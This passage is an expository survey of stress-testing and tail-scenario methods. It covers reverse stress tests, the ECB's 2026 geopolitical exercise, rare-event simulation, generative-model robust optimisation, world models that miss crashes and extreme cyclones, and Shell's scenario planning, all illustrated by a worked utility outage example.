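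The example also shows why plausibility should not be treated as probability. The chance of a shock at a distance of 2.86 or more in any direction is 1.7%, which is above the utility's break-even probability of 1.39%. But a long outage happens only if L is at least 2.86 standard deviations above its average, and the chance of that is 0.21%. A utility that used the 1.7% figure instead would buy the plan by mistake.

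When damage is not linear, the two searches still mirror each other, but the direction of the worst scenario can change as the allowed distance grows. Breuer and colleagues found this in franc loans to the better-rated borrowers in their study. Within a distance of 4, the worst scenario was a fall in the franc, which slightly reduced the value of the interest margin the bank earned in francs but still left an expected profit of 13,859 euros. Within a distance of 6, it was a rise in the franc of 5.74 standard deviations, which increased what borrowers owed and pushed many into default, for an expected loss of 135,203 euros. A bank that tested only moderate shocks would have protected itself against a fall in the franc, when a large rise was the greater danger.

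Shocks can also do more harm together than separately. For the lower-rated franc loans, the exchange rate alone produced 65.3% of the worst loss within a distance of 4, while the separate effects of GDP and interest rates added up to 0.5%. The remaining third came from the factors moving together, so tests of one factor at a time would have missed it.

A reverse stress test that returns one scenario may leave out others that are nearly as plausible. Hurlin and colleagues therefore also keep every scenario that causes the bad outcome and has a d² within a tolerance ε of the minimum. Under a Gaussian distribution, these scenarios have at least exp(−ε/2) times the probability density of the most plausible one. The utility could lose 20 lines in a windier storm (wind 3.08, river 1.54) with 52% of the most plausible scenario's density, or in one dominated by flooding (wind 1.82, river 3.64) with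 8%. With ε at 2, the cut-off is 37%, so the utility would keep the windier storm and drop the flood.

Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, search over distributions instead of single points. They look for the largest expected loss within a KL ball around the reference distribution, against which they judge plausibility. Their solution is the exponential tilt described earlier. For the two weather factors, the tilt shifts the Gaussian distribution in the direction (6.5, 5.5) without changing its spread. Searching over distributions also makes sense for factors such as whether a generator starts, where a distance in standard deviations means little.

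The size of the ball should depend on its purpose. Moving the centre of a Gaussian by distance k requires a radius of k²/2 nats, so centring it on the 20-line storm takes 4.08 nats. Under that distribution, half of all years would have a long outage. The utility's decision changed at only 0.0151 nats, so a ball large enough for finding dangerous weather is much too large for valuing backup.

### Why irrelevant factors can worsen the worst case

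The maximum-loss search needs a value for k. Early researchers chose k so that the region contained a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. For Gaussian factors, the 95% region has a radius of 2.45 with two factors and 4.28 with ten.

If an analyst adds eight factors unrelated to the utility's network, such as rainfall on other continents, the worst case rises from 17 lines to 30, and the network fails a test it previously passed. Each new factor adds a squared term to d², so a typical outcome lies further from the average. The region then has to grow in every direction, including the one that damages the network, to hold 95% of outcomes.

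Breuer and colleagues describe a bond portfolio in ten foreign currencies. One risk manager divides each yield curve, which shows interest rates for different loan lengths, into seven parts and gets 150 factors. Another divides it into 15 parts and gets 310. Both hold the same bonds and use the same 95% rule, but the second manager's maximum loss is 1.4 times as large as the first's.

Breuer, in *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss*, proposed fixing the radius k instead of the probability. If k stays at 2.45, the worst case stays at 17 lines however many irrelevant factors the analyst adds. The region then holds 95% of outcomes with two factors but only 18% with ten, though most of the excluded outcomes are harmless to the network. With Gaussian factors and linear damage, the chance of exceeding the worst case is 0.7% with either two or ten factors,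 so the utility can choose k by deciding what chance it will accept.

The chance of a shock "at least this far out" has the same weakness. It is 1.7% for the 20-line storm in the two-factor model and 61% in the ten-factor one, although the weather and damage are identical. Hurlin and colleagues recommend this measure for comparing scenarios across models, but it is safe only if the models have the same number of factors.

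### Extending the data beyond the record

An analyst who models each factor's distribution correctly may still misjudge how extremes occur together. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) approaches this problem through large-deviations theory, which studies how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink and how those events usually come about. As the loss threshold rises, the scenarios that exceed it cluster around the most likely ways to exceed it. In the utility's Gaussian example, the worst storms would cluster around the direction (6.5, 5.5).

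Deo puts the factors on a common scale, the negative logarithm of the chance of exceeding a given value. A value exceeded 1% of the time scores 4.6, whether it is a wind speed or a river level. Deo calls a scenario plausible if, on this scale, it lies close to the most likely routes to a large loss. The loss function and the distribution of the factors determine those routes, so nobody has to draw a region by hand.

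The method then stretches each past observation. It multiplies the observation's largest factor, z_max, by a number s greater than 1, and any other factor z by s raised to the power ln(1 + z)/ln(1 + z_max). With s = 1.5, an observation of (3, 1) becomes (4.5, 1.22). The analyst keeps the stretched observations whose losses exceed the chosen threshold.

Deo proves that, for sufficiently extreme losses, this stretching leaves the most likely routes unchanged. With n observations, the method can produce events with a probability of about n^(−γ), where γ is s^α and α describes how quickly the factors' tails thin out. If s is 1.5 and α is 1.2, the method can produce events with a probability of roughly 1 in 76,000 from 1,000 observations, compared with about 1 in 1,000 without stretching.

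Deo tested the method on two simulated financial networks, using samples of 250 to 1,000 observations and repeating each test 1,000 times. The benchmark came from a million draws from the true model. Deo also tested two alternatives. The first was a Gaussian copula, which gave each factor its correct distribution but modeled the dependence between factors as Gaussian. The second resampled past observations that exceeded the threshold.

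In a reinsurance network with ten insured objects and 30 firms, Deo set a threshold that losses exceed 0.1% of the time. The Gaussian copula produced no losses above it in 100,000 draws, while the true model would produce 100 on average. Deo's method came close to the true distribution of severe losses. Deo also tested a network of 30 banks and 20 risk factors, in which one bank's default could cause others to default. The banks were connected in three ways: as a hub with spokes, as a core with a periphery, and with every bank linked to every other. At the 1% threshold, Deo's method was more accurate than the two methods it was compared with on all three. At the 0.1% threshold, it also closely reproduced the share of firms in distress and the concentration of losses in the reinsurance network and the fully connected banking network.

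These are strong results, but the simulated data satisfied the theory's assumptions, and the smallest sample had 250 observations, while the utility has only 20 yearly ones. The method also requires the loss to keep growing roughly in proportion to the shocks. The utility's 400 million is a fixed cost, so the utility would have to apply the method to the number of lines out of service instead. Stretching extends only the patterns already in the data. If extreme floods bring down lines in a way that ordinary floods do not, an engineer has to add that to the damage formula.

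### The European Central Bank's 2026 reverse stress test

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 banks to carry out reverse stress tests for geopolitical risk. ECB Banking Supervision reports the results in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*. Each bank had to devise a scenario that would reduce its CET1 ratio, the ratio of its highest-quality capital to its risk-weighted assets, by at least 300 basis points (3 percentage points). No bank could assume new government support. The supervisors chose 300 because the median loss was about 225 to 250 basis points in years when EU banking sectors lost capital, over the past 15 to 20 years. About 20% of the banks set a higher target.

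The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank rather than the most likely one, so its exercise was looser than the mathematical search. Hurlin and colleagues designed a formal version, but their threshold formula lowers a bank's capital ratio by 3% of its starting value rather than by 300 basis points (3 percentage points). A bank that starts at 15% would fall to 14.55% instead of 12%, so an analyst who used the formula as written would look for a much milder crisis.

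Common triggers in the banks' narratives were military conflict, disrupted supply chains and energy supplies, sanctions, loss of confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks included a Middle East conflict with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and others chose escalation in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the US, or tension over Taiwan. Some scenarios were ordinary recessions, while others combined recession with inflation. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others. In many scenarios, bad loans or lower interest income caused most of the capital loss.

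The ECB also found that the shocks varied widely in size relative to each variable's history. ECB Banking Supervision gives two possible explanations when a bank's scenario is too severe to be statistically plausible. The bank may hold such safe assets that only an extraordinary crisis could cause it a 300-basis-point loss. Or its model may respond too weakly to shocks, in which case the bank may be underestimating its risks.

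The same ambiguity can arise at the utility. If its engineers leave the river out of the damage formula, L becomes 5w, and a long outage requires a wind of 4 standard deviations. The chance of that is 0.003%, about a seventieth of the figure from the full formula. The board might conclude that the network is very strong when the model is incomplete. One way to tell the difference is to run the model on a past storm whose damage is known.

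Several other findings suggest that weak models were part of the explanation for at least some banks. In some submissions, losses on loans fell as the economy worsened. Several banks projected little pressure on their liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets they need to meet withdrawals, despite the large loss of capital. Many planned similar responses, with 59% expecting to suspend or cut dividends and 40% to sell portfolios or other assets. Such sales may raise much less if many banks attempt them at once. (The utility's contracts for mobile plant have a similar weakness if neighbouring utilities would need the same machines after the same storm.)

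### Searching through many scenarios

ECB researchers have also worked on replacing the single scenario of a standard stress test with thousands of simulated ones. In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) used a model of 19 euro area economies and about 90 banks. They drew economic shocks from history, varied the model's parameters to reflect uncertainty about them, and simulated the five years from the end of 2022. The banking system started with a CET1 ratio of 15.2%.

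| Horizon | Average CET1 ratio | Worst 5% of simulations fall below | Worst 1% fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.2% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| 3 years | 13.9% | 11.8% | 7.2% |
| 5 years | 12.8% | 9.5% | −3.2% |

The average changes little, but the worst 1% of outcomes becomes far worse over time. In the model, weakened banks lend less, which harms the economy and causes more losses at the banks. A one-year test would miss most of this. But the five-year figure is probably too bleak, because the model does not let banks raise new capital or receive a rescue.

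With a set of simulations like this, a supervisor can run either search by sorting the scenarios. She can keep every one in which the ratio falls below 10%, or keep the worst 1% and see what they have in common. Aikman and colleagues then choose the severe scenarios that best fit a particular narrative, such as a collapse in lending. Unlike a story written by a committee, these scenarios come from a simulated distribution, so the supervisor can attach a probability to them, although that probability depends on the model being right.

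*MuSE*, by Brautigam, Figueres and colleagues, describes another ECB tool. It builds scenarios by drawing past trading days at random and using each day's movements in all the financial variables, which preserves the links between them. An economic model then works out the effects on variables such as GDP. To produce enough crises, the researchers can draw days from past crises more often than they occurred. This makes crises more common in the simulations, so the share that end badly is not an estimate of the chance of a crisis. Shocks to stock markets and government debt caused the largest losses of bank capital.

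Planners who cannot run thousands of scenarios can use fewer, well-spaced ones. *Systematic Scenario Selection* (2013) describes a sparse grid of scenarios with a chosen severity, drawn from a plausible joint distribution, as a middle ground between handpicked scenarios and reverse stress tests.

### How much depends on the reference distribution

The main objection to all these methods is that a plausibility estimate is only as reliable as its reference distribution. Aikman and colleagues raise this objection to the Mahalanobis distance, because the distribution is hard to specify with many variables or when outcomes fall into two separate clusters. Their simulations avoid the formula but use the model and its historical shocks as the reference distribution instead.

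The utility can change its assumptions about wind and river levels to see how much they matter. The table compares Gaussian distributions with a Student distribution, which has the same variances but makes extreme values more common.

| Assumption | Most plausible 20-line storm (wind, river) | Distance | Chance of a long outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, correlation 0 | 2.94, 1.76 | 3.43 | 0.03% |
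| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 2.65, 2.24 | 2.86 | 0.21% |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.9 | 2.52, 2.46 | 2.56 | 0.52% |
| Student (4 degrees of freedom), correlation 0.5 | 2.65, 2.24 | 2.86 | 0.78% |
| Student (4 degrees of freedom), correlation 0.9 | 2.52, 2.46 | 2.56 | 1.1% |

The chance of a long outage varies by a factor of 37 across the rows, and 20 years of data would not settle which row is right. The storm changes much less. Every row combines strong wind with high water, so the utility should check whether its generators would flood, regardless of which row it believes. This suggests using plausibility searches to find scenarios and other evidence to estimate their probabilities. The objection then matters much less, although it still applies if an error in the reference distribution makes the search miss a whole class of scenarios.

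The Swiss franc loans show how a reference distribution can mislead. The worst scenario within a distance of 6 put the euro at 1.19 francs, which many committees would have dismissed as far-fetched. In August 2011, less than two years after the paper appeared, the euro fell almost to parity with the franc. The comparison is loose, since the model looked only one year ahead. But a bank that stopped its search at a distance of 4 would have prepared its better-rated franc loans for a fall in the franc rather than a rise.

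Some methods rely less on an assumed distribution. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, estimate the average conditions behind large losses directly from data, without assuming a Gaussian or other standard distribution. This helps a bank with many bad trading days on record, but the utility has no long outages to learn from. Vallotto (2025), writing for the ECB, combines indicators that compare a scenario with history with forward-looking ones, so the past is at least not the only standard.

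A better test is whether a method would have found what later happened. Friedman, Huang and Huang (2010) ran such a test for the credit risk of single borrowers in *Finding Stress Scenarios that Get the Job Done*. On some measures, their scenarios came closer to later events than those from earlier methods. This is encouraging evidence that a systematic search can anticipate real outcomes, but far more data is available on credit risk than the utility has.

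None of these checks helps much with a danger that has hardly any history. In the ECB exercise, 86 of the 110 banks listed cyberattacks as an operational disruption in their scenarios, and 57 ranked them first. An analyst could assign a distance to a cyberattack that shuts down a region's grid, but the number would come almost entirely from her own assumptions. Instead, she can search without probabilities for the conditions under which a policy fails, as some scenario planners do, or build a simulator of how the attack would spread.

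## Generating tail scenarios with simulators and learned world models

A simulator can produce events that are missing from the record, but a rare event is just as rare in a faithful simulation. An event with probability p per run occurs about once every 1/p runs. In the Gaussian storm model, where wind and high water together bring down power lines, a long outage has a yearly probability of 0.21%, so the utility would have to simulate about 470 years for each long outage.

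Estimating the probability p requires simulating many outages. The standard error relative to p is roughly one over the square root of the number of outages observed, so a relative standard error of 10% requires 100 outages, or about 47,000 simulated years. If each year takes an hour on a detailed grid model, one computer would need more than five years. The utility's earlier simulation of 10,000 years produced 120 outages, for an estimate of 1.2% with a standard error of 0.11 percentage points. The break-even probability of 1.39% is less than two standard errors away, so chance alone could have put the estimate on the wrong side of it.

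### Making rare events common

*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) calls plain sampling inefficient for highly reliable systems and describes two alternatives. One is importance sampling, in which the analyst draws scenarios from a distribution g that makes the event common and corrects for this with weights. If f is the original distribution, each scenario s gets the weight

w(s) = f(s)/g(s).

The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the scenarios in which the event happens, divided by the total number of runs.

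The utility can centre its simulated storms on the 20-line storm that the reverse stress test found. About half of all simulated years then have an outage. The weight for a storm that brings down L more lines than average is exp(4.08 − 0.408L). At L = 20 the weight is 0.017, because such a storm is about 59 times as common in the shifted simulation as in the original.

Suppose ten runs bring down 9, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 22, 24, 26 and 30 lines. The last five cause long outages, and their weights are 0.0112, 0.0075, 0.0033, 0.0015 and 0.0003. Dividing the sum of these weights, 0.024, by the ten runs gives an estimate of 0.24%, close to the true 0.21%. Ten ordinary runs would have a 98% chance of containing no long outage. To reach a relative standard error of 10%, the utility needs about 320 weighted runs instead of 47,000 ordinary ones.

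The estimate can still be badly wrong if the analyst has overlooked another way the event can happen. Suppose a cyberattack causes a long outage in 0.2% of years, whatever the weather. Shifting the storms does not make attacks more common, so there is a 53% chance that 320 runs contain none. In that case, the estimate will be about 0.21% when the true probability is about 0.41%, and the analyst will not be able to detect the error from the runs.

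The other alternative is multilevel splitting, which engineers often use in a form called subset simulation. It breaks a rare event into less rare steps. The utility simulates 1,000 years and keeps the 10% or so in which at least 9 lines fail. It copies those years until it has 1,000 again and continues each copy from the moment the ninth line failed, with fresh random weather. About 11% of the copies reach 16 failed lines. The utility repeats the process with those, and about 19% of the new copies reach 20. The estimated chance of at least 20 failures in a year is 0.10 × 0.11 × 0.19, or 0.21%. The last round contains about 190 outages of this size, whereas 3,000 ordinary runs would have produced about six.

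Splitting works without a shifted distribution but needs a measure of progress towards the event. If the utility measures progress only by the number of failed lines, it will discard simulated years in which few lines fail while the river rises towards the standby generators. Climate scientists also use such methods. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a rare-event sampling algorithm for a climate model with an AI emulator, a fast learned approximation.

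### Steering a simulator towards failure

Sometimes the planner wants to know how a system could fail before estimating how often it will. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for the most likely path from a starting state to a failure. A reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, chooses the disturbances at each step. It receives a reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. The method does not require access to the simulator's internal workings.

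If the program were rewarded only for failures, it would have little to learn from, since almost every early attempt ends safely. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a standard remedy, subtracting points in proportion to how far a safe run ended from failure. In the utility's case, a storm that fells 15 lines would lose 5 points and one that fells 8 would lose 12, so the scores can guide the search toward storms that fell 20. The result is a reverse stress test for a whole sequence of events. As with a single scenario, the likelihood of that one sequence is not the probability of an outage.

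A search can be faster still if a computer can calculate how each input changes the outcome. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model that allows this calculation to alter Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to the starting conditions until the simulated storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, which indicates a stronger storm. They found similar storms starting from four other Atlantic hurricanes. Because the changes were small, there is reason to take these storms seriously, but planners cannot infer from this how often the atmosphere would produce them.

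### An ambiguity set around a generative model

A planner choosing a policy needs both scenarios and weights for them, and the scenarios that matter change with the policy. Brenner and Amin address both problems. They fit a generative model, a program that turns random numbers into new scenarios, to the record and use the model's distribution as the centre of a KL ball. The adversary can then raise the probability of any scenario the model can produce, including ones missing from the record. The method proceeds in rounds.

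1. Start with a policy, draw a large sample from the generator and calculate what each scenario would cost under that policy.
2. Apply the exponential tilt, which moves the sample towards the worst case for that policy.
3. Draw a small batch of scenarios in proportion to the tilted probabilities. Alternatively, fit a Gaussian to the random numbers behind the costly scenarios and draw fresh ones from it, mixed with some from the original generator.
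4. Give each scenario an importance weight, so that the batch still represents the generator's own probabilities.
5. Add the batch to the scenarios already held, solve the robust problem on the whole set and return to the first step with the new policy.

For the utility, the first round would produce mostly severe storms. Once the policy includes standby generators, those storms cost much less, so the next round would produce floods that disable the generators. A fixed list of scenarios drawn up before the utility bought the generators could easily have left out those floods.

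The method uses one radius to choose scenarios and another, usually smaller, to weight them, because a ball large enough to include dangerous weather is much too large for valuing backup. A planner can therefore consider extreme scenarios without treating them as common.

The tilt works poorly when the costliest scenarios cost the same under every policy. For example, it would draw many samples of an earthquake that destroys the network whether or not the utility has generators, but those samples wouldn't help the utility decide whether to buy generators.

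Brenner and Amin first tested the method on the retailer who orders five products. They knew the true distribution of demand, in which a shock raised demand for all five in 5% of periods, and drew 300 records of each length. They then changed demand in four ways and measured each policy's cost. The table gives the median percentage by which that cost exceeded the lowest achievable, for records of 16 and 128 periods. "Learned" refers to a log-normal model, in which the logarithm of demand is Gaussian, with fresh draws near the worst case.

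| Change in demand | No hedge, 16 | Wasserstein, 16 | Learned, 16 | No hedge, 128 | Wasserstein, 128 | Learned, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher for every product | 643 | 80 | 52 | 129 | 24 | 35 |
| More extreme shocks | 154 | 39 | 52 | 88 | 45 | 56 |
| New shocks to other products | 434 | 92 | 47 | 98 | 30 | 35 |
| Separate shocks become joint | 244 | 154 | 31 | 39 | 18 | 15 |

With 16 periods of data, the learned model did best against three of the four changes. Its advantage was largest when the recorded shocks hit one product at a time and later shocks hit all five together. With 128 periods, the Wasserstein ball did better against three of the four, so the learned model's structure helps most when data are scarce.

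That structure came mainly from the researchers' choice of model. A neural network did about as well, but on every 16-period record, validation left it at its log-normal starting point, with no further training. After a general rise in demand, a Gaussian model of raw demand had an excess cost of 229% instead of 52%, and a model that could not go beyond the record's range had 490%. True demand was a mixture of two log-normal distributions, so the log-normal model had roughly the right kind of tail. A utility with 20 years of data could not check its own choice of model this way.

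Steering the draws mattered as well. When the researchers only resampled the log-normal model's ordinary output, the excess cost was 238%, although they evaluated the same number of scenarios, 356. Only about four of those would exceed the top 1% level for any one product. (This experiment used a single round, so it did not test the benefit of returning to the search after each new policy.)

The second experiment used twelve rounds. A planner for the Texas grid divides a capital budget of $21.5 billion a year among wind, solar, gas, batteries and transmission lines in 20 zones. Each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs $10,000. Each scenario is one day, described by 1,440 numbers, and the planner can hold at most 48. The records came from 2001 to 2010. The researchers scored the plans on 2011 to 2014, as ordinary years, and on 2020, when peak demand was the most extreme of 2001 to 2020. The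 table gives the cost in 2020, in billions of dollars a year, for one pair of radii.

| Record | KL ball around the record | Recorded days moved by distance | KL ball around a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 53.6 | 36.0 | 33.1 |
| 1 year | 43.4 | 34.5 | 33.0 |
| 5 years | 46.3 | 33.3 | 32.7 |

Across all five pairs of radii, using the learned model instead of moving recorded days saved $2.3–6.5 billion with half a year of data and $0.07–0.76 billion with five years. With at least a year of data, the learned model cost up to $0.45 billion more in ordinary years.

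These are large savings for planners with short records, but the test was easier than it may sound. The worst days of 2020 were severe because high demand coincided with little wind and sun, and half a year of data already contained that pattern. Demand on those days was no higher than in 2001 to 2010. The generator combined values in new ways but kept each one within the record's range, apart from some smoothing. A much simpler statistical model did almost as well as the neural network. The researchers also chose parts of the design after comparing results on the test days, including those of 2020.

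The generator estimated frequency poorly. With half a year of data, it produced days beyond the decade's 99th percentile of demand net of renewable output about 2.1 times as often as they occurred. The same error would turn a true outage probability of 0.8% into an estimate of about 1.7% and lead the utility to buy backup it should not buy.

The size of such errors cannot be estimated from the record, so the method has no finite-sample guarantee. Brenner and Amin also do not prove that the rounds settle on a final plan. In half of the 200 runs they checked, one more step changed the cost in 2020 by more than $0.5 billion.

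### Altering the generator or searching inside it

Brenner and Amin reweight the output of a fixed generator, whereas Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, let the adversary alter the generator itself. Their ambiguity set contains every version of the generator whose reconstruction loss, a measure of how badly it reproduces the original data, stays below a limit. They prove that this limit also bounds KL(Q‖P), the reversed divergence that allows outcomes absent from the nominal distribution Q. The adversary retrains the generator to produce data on which the decision performs worse, with a penalty if the generator reproduces the original data too poorly.

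They tested the method by training a model to forecast electricity data, using 2023 and 2024 data from part of California, and then testing it on 14 datasets from other years or from Texas, Queensland and Britain. The average squared error was 0.0163, compared with 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0288 for a standard KL ball and 0.0271 for adding generated data to the training set. This is good evidence that the method helps a forecaster cope with a new region, but the test sets were mostly ordinary data from other places rather than data from disasters.

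The limit on reconstruction loss may be too loose for disasters. A generator that moves 5% of its output from calm years to outages adds only about 0.05 nats to the reversed divergence, so it can still reproduce 20 calm years well. The kind of outage it produces depends on its design and training rather than on the record.

*A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-Stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Brenner, Khorramfar and colleagues, 2025) presents AGRO, a method that compresses each scenario into a few latent variables and draws a ball in that smaller space, sized to cover 95% of cases. Once the ball is set, AGRO no longer uses probabilities. It starts from several random points in the ball, moves in the direction that raises the cost fastest, and keeps the worst scenario it finds. It then adds that scenario to the planning problem, solves the problem again and repeats the search.

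On a model of the New England grid, AGRO reduced costs by 8% compared with a standard method, from $11.3 billion to $10.4 billion. The standard method produced a plan for days when wind and solar output fell to zero and immediately recovered. In a simulated production and distribution problem, the saving was at most 1.8%.

The results depended strongly on the number of hidden values. With four, AGRO gave the 8% saving, but with two it missed realistic dangers and the cost rose to $14.9 billion. In the smallest production problem, however, four values made the planner produce too much in preparation for unrealistic demand.

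The 95% boundary also makes AGRO better suited to moderately bad scenarios than to rare disasters. In the utility's two-factor storm model, even the most plausible storm that causes a long outage lies outside the region covering 95% of cases. If the utility enlarged the region to include that storm, AGRO would require the policy to withstand the outage, however unlikely it was.

### Events missing from the training data

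All these methods assume that the generator can produce the dangerous event. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this assumption for learned models that predict what a car's camera will show next. Driving datasets contain very few crashes, partly because the human drivers who collect the data usually avoid them. Dangerous moments in the data therefore nearly always end safely.

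The researchers took 100 dashcam videos of real crashes and tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on them. For each video, they gave the models a frame from half a second before impact and the car's actual path. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. Often the simulated car left the path it was supposed to follow, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In some videos the other vehicle vanished.

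The remedy was to train a new model on 6,194 clips of real crashes along with ordinary driving, giving extra weight to the parts of the picture containing other road users. This model generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also generated collisions in 8% of 50 safe clips from the same collection of dashcam footage, compared with 2% for the older models. It did so in no more than 1% of 100 clips from an ordinary driving dataset.

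The new model also improved driving decisions. In six trials with a research van, a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and each model helped choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model chose braking every time, compared with 30% of the time for Vista. Before the crossing, the correct choice was to drive on, which Vista made every time and the new model made 90% of the time, braking too early in the remaining cases. On 200 harder simulated scenes, the driving score was 0.783 with the new model and 0.637 with Vista. Always picking the better option would have scored 0.959.

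The generated collisions still provide little evidence of how common collisions are, because about half of the training samples came from the accident collection. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, note that anyone who oversamples rare events must recalibrate their probabilities. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is heading for a crash, and the model detects 86% of these while raising a false alarm in 1% of the others. Only about 8% of its predicted collisions would then be real. Braking may still be sensible because it has so little downside, but a planner who treated every predicted collision as real would greatly overestimate the danger.

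Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms more severe than those in its training data. They removed all cyclones of category 3 or higher from the training data of FourCastNet. The resulting model was about as accurate as before on everyday global weather but could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, so it had applied what it learned from strong storms elsewhere.

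AI models that forecast typical cyclones well may not be able to produce record-breaking ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three leading models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physical forecasting system by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe. But their storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, even after further training on other data. ERA5 is fairly coarse and smooths out the strongest winds.

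Physics-based models are more credible beyond the historical record, because their equations also apply to conditions that nobody has observed. The UNSEEN method, which Met Office researchers introduced in 2017, runs such a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treats each run as a winter that could have happened. After checking that the simulated rainfall had the same statistics as the observed rainfall, the researchers counted how often it broke records. They estimated a 7% chance each winter of a record-wet month in south-east England, and a 34% chance that at least one of several regions of England and Wales would break its own record. The method uses plain sampling, so it suits events with a probability of several per cent. It also relies on the model simulating extremes correctly, which the check on ordinary winters supports but cannot prove.

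Evidence from driving, cyclones and the Texas grid suggests that learned models can combine familiar conditions in new ways and can sometimes apply a danger seen in one place to another, but are much less reliable at producing events stronger than any in their data. The utility should therefore train its world model on long outages from other grids rather than on its own 20 calm years. For winds stronger than any on record, a physical model is better.

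### When the search finds faults in the simulator

A search for the worst case also selects for scenarios where the simulator overstates the damage. Suppose 1,000 equally plausible storms would each bring down 12 lines, but the simulator's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 lines. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 22 on average. The search will return a storm that appears to cause a long outage, although none of them would. A more thorough search makes this problem worse. With only ten storms, the highest estimate would be about 17 on average, and there would usually be no false alarm.

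This is model exploitation, and the optimiser's curse is the same problem in the opposite direction. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the curse in world models, where optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. In a robust problem both errors can occur together, and the utility could buy protection against an impossible storm while relying on generators that work only in the simulation.

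The most direct check is to run the dangerous scenario through another simulator. If the second simulator's errors are the same size as the first's but independent of them, the false alarm has a 0.4% chance of reaching 20 lines again. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) builds this check into the search. Its method finds failures in a faster, less detailed simulator, then uses each one as a demonstration to train a program that looks for a similar failure in a detailed simulator. This takes fewer runs of the detailed simulator, but it may miss dangers that appear only there.

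Independence is hard to achieve because two simulators may use the same weather data or the same formula for how lines fail, in which case they can agree and both be wrong. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that a model used to evaluate policies provides weaker evidence when it is not independent of the system under test.

Planners can also compare generated scenarios with real events. Brenner and Amin found that their most severe generated days were an average distance of 0.424 from the nearest real day, compared with 0.367 for real days of similar severity. Solar output was also less correlated across zones in the generated days, at 0.82 compared with 0.87 in the real days. By these measures, the generated days were somewhat less realistic than real ones. The researchers caution that a small distance does not prove realism, and that a large one may only mean the event is new.

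A better-designed search can avoid some of these errors from the start. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) starts with a crash and works backwards to how the cars got there. Earlier researchers had placed the second car at random, which often gave the model a starting point unlike anything in its training data and led to implausible paths. Kim and Choi place it where a model of normal traffic would expect a car. Simulated drivers trained on the resulting scenarios had 31% fewer collisions in dangerous situations drawn from real traffic data. This result is stronger evidence than a realistic appearance because the drivers were tested on cases separate from the generated scenarios.

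Another common check is to train several models and reject any scenario for which their predictions differ. This removes many errors, but predictions also differ for real events unlike those in the training data. Suppose the utility has three flood models, and only one predicts that water will reach the standby generators. Rejecting that scenario could hide the most serious flaw in the backup plan, while accepting it could mean paying to move the generators unnecessarily. Counting how many models agree cannot establish which prediction is right, but a survey of the ground level at the site might.

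## Formalising scenario planning

A simulator can vary only the quantities its builders chose to include. Scenario planners work on the earlier question of which developments matter, usually in a workshop and often without mathematics. Formal methods make parts of that work repeatable and can search far more combinations of developments than workshop participants have time to discuss.

### Shell's scenarios

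The best-known form of scenario planning developed at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where Pierre Wack led the scenario planners from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes an early attempt at Shell's French company. Planners combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. The scenarios gave managers little help because they only restated uncertainties the managers already knew about.

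Wack's group then studied the forces behind the oil market and tried to separate what was already settled from what was still open. Wack compared the settled part to flooding on the Ganges, where monsoon rain on the upper river is bound to bring high water to the cities downstream within days. The planners sorted oil-exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by how much revenue they could usefully spend. No country ranked high on both, so those with the most oil had little reason to pump as much as importers were counting on. By 1973, a steep price rise therefore looked settled, although its timing and size still looked open.

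In September 1972 the planners presented two families of stories to Shell's top managers, one in which a supply disruption came around 1975 and one in which supply somehow kept up with demand. One story in the second family needed what they called three miracles: huge discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters happy to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. It showed managers how much they usually took for granted in their plans. Shell then asked its main operating companies to test their current strategies against two of the disruption stories and one in which the world muddled through.

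The disruption came in autumn 1973. That year's scenarios also included two "phantom" versions in which it arrived 5 or 15 years late, which Shell used to measure how much it would regret preparing too early. The utility can make the same calculation. If it buys the backup plan and no long outage comes, it will have spent 25 million after 5 years and 75 million after 15.

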